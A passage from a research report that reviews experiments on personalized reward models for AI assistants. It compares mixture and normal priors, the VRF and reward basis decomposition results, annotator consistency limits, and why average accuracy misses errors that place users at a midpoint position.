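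The "groups" in these tests are rating criteria, not people. Shen and colleagues also trained only on pairs where some criteria disagreed, which inflated the rate of disagreement. The experiment shows that a mixture can separate criteria and apply the right one when the user names it, but it doesn't test whether people fall into groups.

### Fitting a new user from a few answers

Users rarely state the criterion behind a choice, so most systems have to infer it. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) score responses with the same kind of weighted sum as Chidambaram and colleagues, but their model learns the features from many raters instead of being given them in advance. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, using logistic regression. As they describe it, the method has no prior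 over users' weights, so other people influence the estimate only through the features.

The experiment used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. After ten answers from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70 percent of their choices. Fitting personal weights to the features of a pooled model did no better than the pooled model alone, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. Two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same number of answers in their prompts. Both date from 2024, and newer models might do better.

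A second experiment came closer to real preferences by using eight or ten existing reward models, all trained on human choices, as simulated users. The system was given 50 answers from each new user and matched or beat the pooled baseline in most cases. However, Barreto and colleagues had removed every example on which two or fewer users disagreed with the majority. They also conjecture that the advantage would be greater with real individuals, because each reward model already averages over many people.

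For a fixed number of comparisons, their error bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater, so their theory favors collecting data that way. This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to get several answers from each person, but the bound concerns the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on new data. It doesn't guarantee that one comparison per rater is enough to learn how raters differ, and Chidambaram and colleagues proved that one is not enough when there are two evenly opposed groups.

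### A mixture prior against a single bell curve

Lee and colleagues' own method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), comes closest to testing this report's argument. It represents each user as a bell curve in a space of preferences. The curve's center is the best estimate of what the user wants, and its width is the uncertainty in that estimate. VRF compares this curve with learned profiles, each with its own reward function, and gives more weight to the nearest ones.

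The prior is an equal mixture of those profiles. Lee and colleagues also ran versions with a standard normal prior and with no penalty for departing from a prior. The table gives the average accuracy for users seen in training and for new users.

| Dataset | Pooled model | VRF, normal prior | VRF, no prior penalty | VRF, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 90.4% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
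| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 60.9% | 61.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| PRISM (real participants) | 60.1% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 61.8% |

A normal prior removes nearly all of the gain over the pooled model on TL;DR and PRISM. On PersonalLLM and PRISM, it performs worse than no prior penalty, although the difference on PRISM is no larger than the variation between runs.

This is encouraging for mixture priors, but VRF learned the centers and spreads of its mixture from data, while the normal prior had a fixed center and spread. Some of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from having the right spread, which mattered more than shape in the earlier calculations when answers were few. A fairer comparison would use a single normal prior fitted to the same users.

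The parts of VRF also depend on one another. Training normally gives less weight to comparisons on which the profiles disagree. Without this weighting, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 percent, below the pooled model, even with the mixture prior in place. The separate losses from removing each part add up to far more than the total gain, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the prior.

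The gain also depended on how much users disagreed. Lee and colleagues ran PersonalLLM with three levels of diversity, and VRF's lead over the pooled model shrank from 4.9 percentage points to 4.0 and then 1.9 as the simulated users became more alike. In their tests on new PRISM users with one to nine answers each, VRF's lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single answer.

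VRF improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right fell from 8.4 percentage points with the pooled model to 2.7 with VRF. Better probabilities make it easier to determine when the system should ask another question.

### Planted camps and real people

A gain over a pooled model doesn't prove that a system has learned anything about individuals, since the new method may simply have learned the shared preferences better. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate these two explanations by splitting each user's weights into two parts:

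$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

All users share w̄, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. A penalty on large departures works like a bell-shaped prior centered on the population average. Setting every δ_u to zero turns the fitted model into a pooled one, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contribute.

Eldagla and colleagues first checked that the method could find differences they had built into the data. In one test, they used 60 synthetic users with different tastes. In another, they took the real pairs of responses in PRISM and altered their numerical representations so that two groups of users had exactly opposite preferences. They then looked for differences in the original choices.

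| Data | Accuracy with shared preferences only | Accuracy with the user's own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 60 synthetic users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with two planted camps | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM with nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| Community Alignment, new users, 5 answers each | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Community Alignment, new users, 50 answers each | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The planted advantage did not appear in the real data, which came from Community Alignment, a set of choices by people in five countries. The main analysis used 200 of these people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the parts of the model specific to each person changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Personalization brought no gain even for users with at least 250 comparisons, who should have been the easiest to learn about.

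Shrinkage doesn't explain this result, because removing the penalty altogether didn't help either. In the PRISM test with planted camps, the method told opposite groups apart with the same single-peaked prior and 15 comparisons per person. A population-average prior may therefore do little harm when preferences are strong and choices are consistent, as in the earlier low-noise example.

A pooled model may have done so well on Community Alignment because users shared the strongest pattern in their choices. In a version that allowed only one direction of preference, users could favor that direction to different degrees or favor its opposite. Only 13 of 1,000 fits to individual users, over five runs, came out reversed. Users could still have split into opposing camps on some weaker pattern.

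Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their result. The weaker of the two planted signals was half the size of a typical difference between two responses, so the method might have missed subtler preferences. The method also relied on a single existing reward model to represent the responses. If its representation omits a difference that matters to users, no choice of weights can recover it.

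Lee and colleagues' gain of 1.7 points on PRISM can be reconciled with this null result. VRF retrains the underlying language model and uses a different training objective, so it could have learned the shared preferences better. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, a better estimate of shared preferences alone raised accuracy on PRISM from 59.0 to 63.3 percent. Testing VRF with one user's answers swapped for another's would show how much of its gain depends on the individual user's answers.

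At least one earlier success was partly due to a software error. LoRe, a personalization method from 2025, represents each user with weights on a few shared reward functions. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred responses as ordinary text. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from its punctuation. Fixing this cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model it started from. Lee and colleagues report 60.0 for LoRe on PRISM, so the error probably didn't affect their comparison.

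### Where personalization gains little or does harm

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the benefit of personalization depended on how much users disagreed. In P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built from opposite preferences, almost every pair of responses divides the users. When disagreement was strong, the methods differed by up to 36 percent.

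Most methods performed about equally well on the TL;DR data, which comes from five human annotators. At least one annotator dissented on about half of the pairs, but each annotator agreed with the majority on 81 to 87 percent of them. Even perfect personalization could therefore improve on the majority's choices by only 13 to 19 percentage points.

Average accuracy can still hide a large benefit of personalization for a few people. One of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time, and the pooled model failed to capture that user's preferences. Training a separate model for each user solved this problem. The method with the best average accuracy, which shares information among users, solved it only partly. A developer who chose a method by its average score could therefore pick one that serves users in the minority worse.

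Dong and colleagues gave each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user, which is an extreme form of hard clustering. This did only slightly better than the pooled model, perhaps because there were so few existing users that the nearest match was not close.

Personalization sometimes damaged other abilities. When Dong and colleagues further trained a reward model that was already good at evaluating safety and reasoning on individual users' choices, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 percent. The losses were substantial on the two synthetic datasets and negligible on TL;DR. They trained a separate model for each user, so the result may not apply to methods that keep a shared model fixed and adjust only a few personal weights.

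### Whether annotators' choices are stable

Differences between annotators may not reflect lasting preferences. People often compare two nearly equal replies and may choose differently the next day. Hard clustering produces groups even from pure noise.

Synthetic users answer with perfect consistency by design, which may be one reason methods work so much better on them. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9 on a standard scale of reliability, but none of their datasets includes the repeated questions needed to measure it. They also cite research showing that people answer less consistently when they have no strong attitude or when the options barely differ.

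Inconsistency limits what any model can achieve. If people make the same choice with probability a when they see the same pair again, and their two answers are independent given their preferences, then no model can predict their choices with an accuracy above

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If people repeat 80 percent of their choices, a model can predict at most 89 percent of them correctly. If they repeat only 60 percent, the limit is 72 percent. In the second case, a pooled model that scores 67 percent would be within 5 points of the limit, so personalization could improve it only slightly.

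In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) takes the opposite view, that disagreement is information that pooled training discards. She cites findings that models systematically mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well. These findings don't by themselves rule out noise, because an annotator who answers at random is also unpredictable. Agreement with the majority well below 50 percent would be better evidence, since random answers to two-way choices would agree about half the time. The simulated minority user in PersonalLLM has agreement that low, but none of the five human annotators in TL;DR comes close. Gârbacea also shows a pooled model falling between clusters of users, but the figure is an illustration and doesn't plot real preferences.

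A stronger reply to the noise objection is that noise in a person's past answers can't help predict her future ones. If her own record predicts her later choices better than somebody else's record does, at least some of the difference between them is stable. When Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison, a user's own fitted preferences beat another user's by 40 percentage points on the synthetic data, but there was almost no difference on PRISM and Community Alignment. The reply is sound in principle, but the last two datasets don't support it.

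These results don't show that people lack stable preferences. Two replies to a political question may differ mainly in clarity or completeness, and people with opposite views can agree on which is better written, so their choices in such cases reveal little about their politics. Broockman found lasting views on particular issues by asking policy questions repeatedly. Asking annotators to repeat some of their comparisons would show whether their choices between AI responses are also stable.

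### Accuracy scores and midpoint errors

None of these experiments measures how often a deployed assistant wrongly assumes that people hold a middle position on moral or political questions, and there appears to be no published study that does. Kim and colleagues studied moral choices, but on a website about car accidents. PRISM includes conversations about values, but the studies that use it report average accuracy across all kinds of requests.

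Average accuracy is also poorly suited to detecting this error. Suppose a woman's true position is +2 and a system with a normal prior places her at 0.64, as in the earlier example. If she chooses between replies at −2 and +2, the system correctly predicts +2 and scores the same as a system that placed her correctly. The mistake shows up only if one of the replies is near the middle. If the replies were at 0.5 and +2, she would choose +2, but the system would predict 0.5 because it is closer to its estimate of her position.
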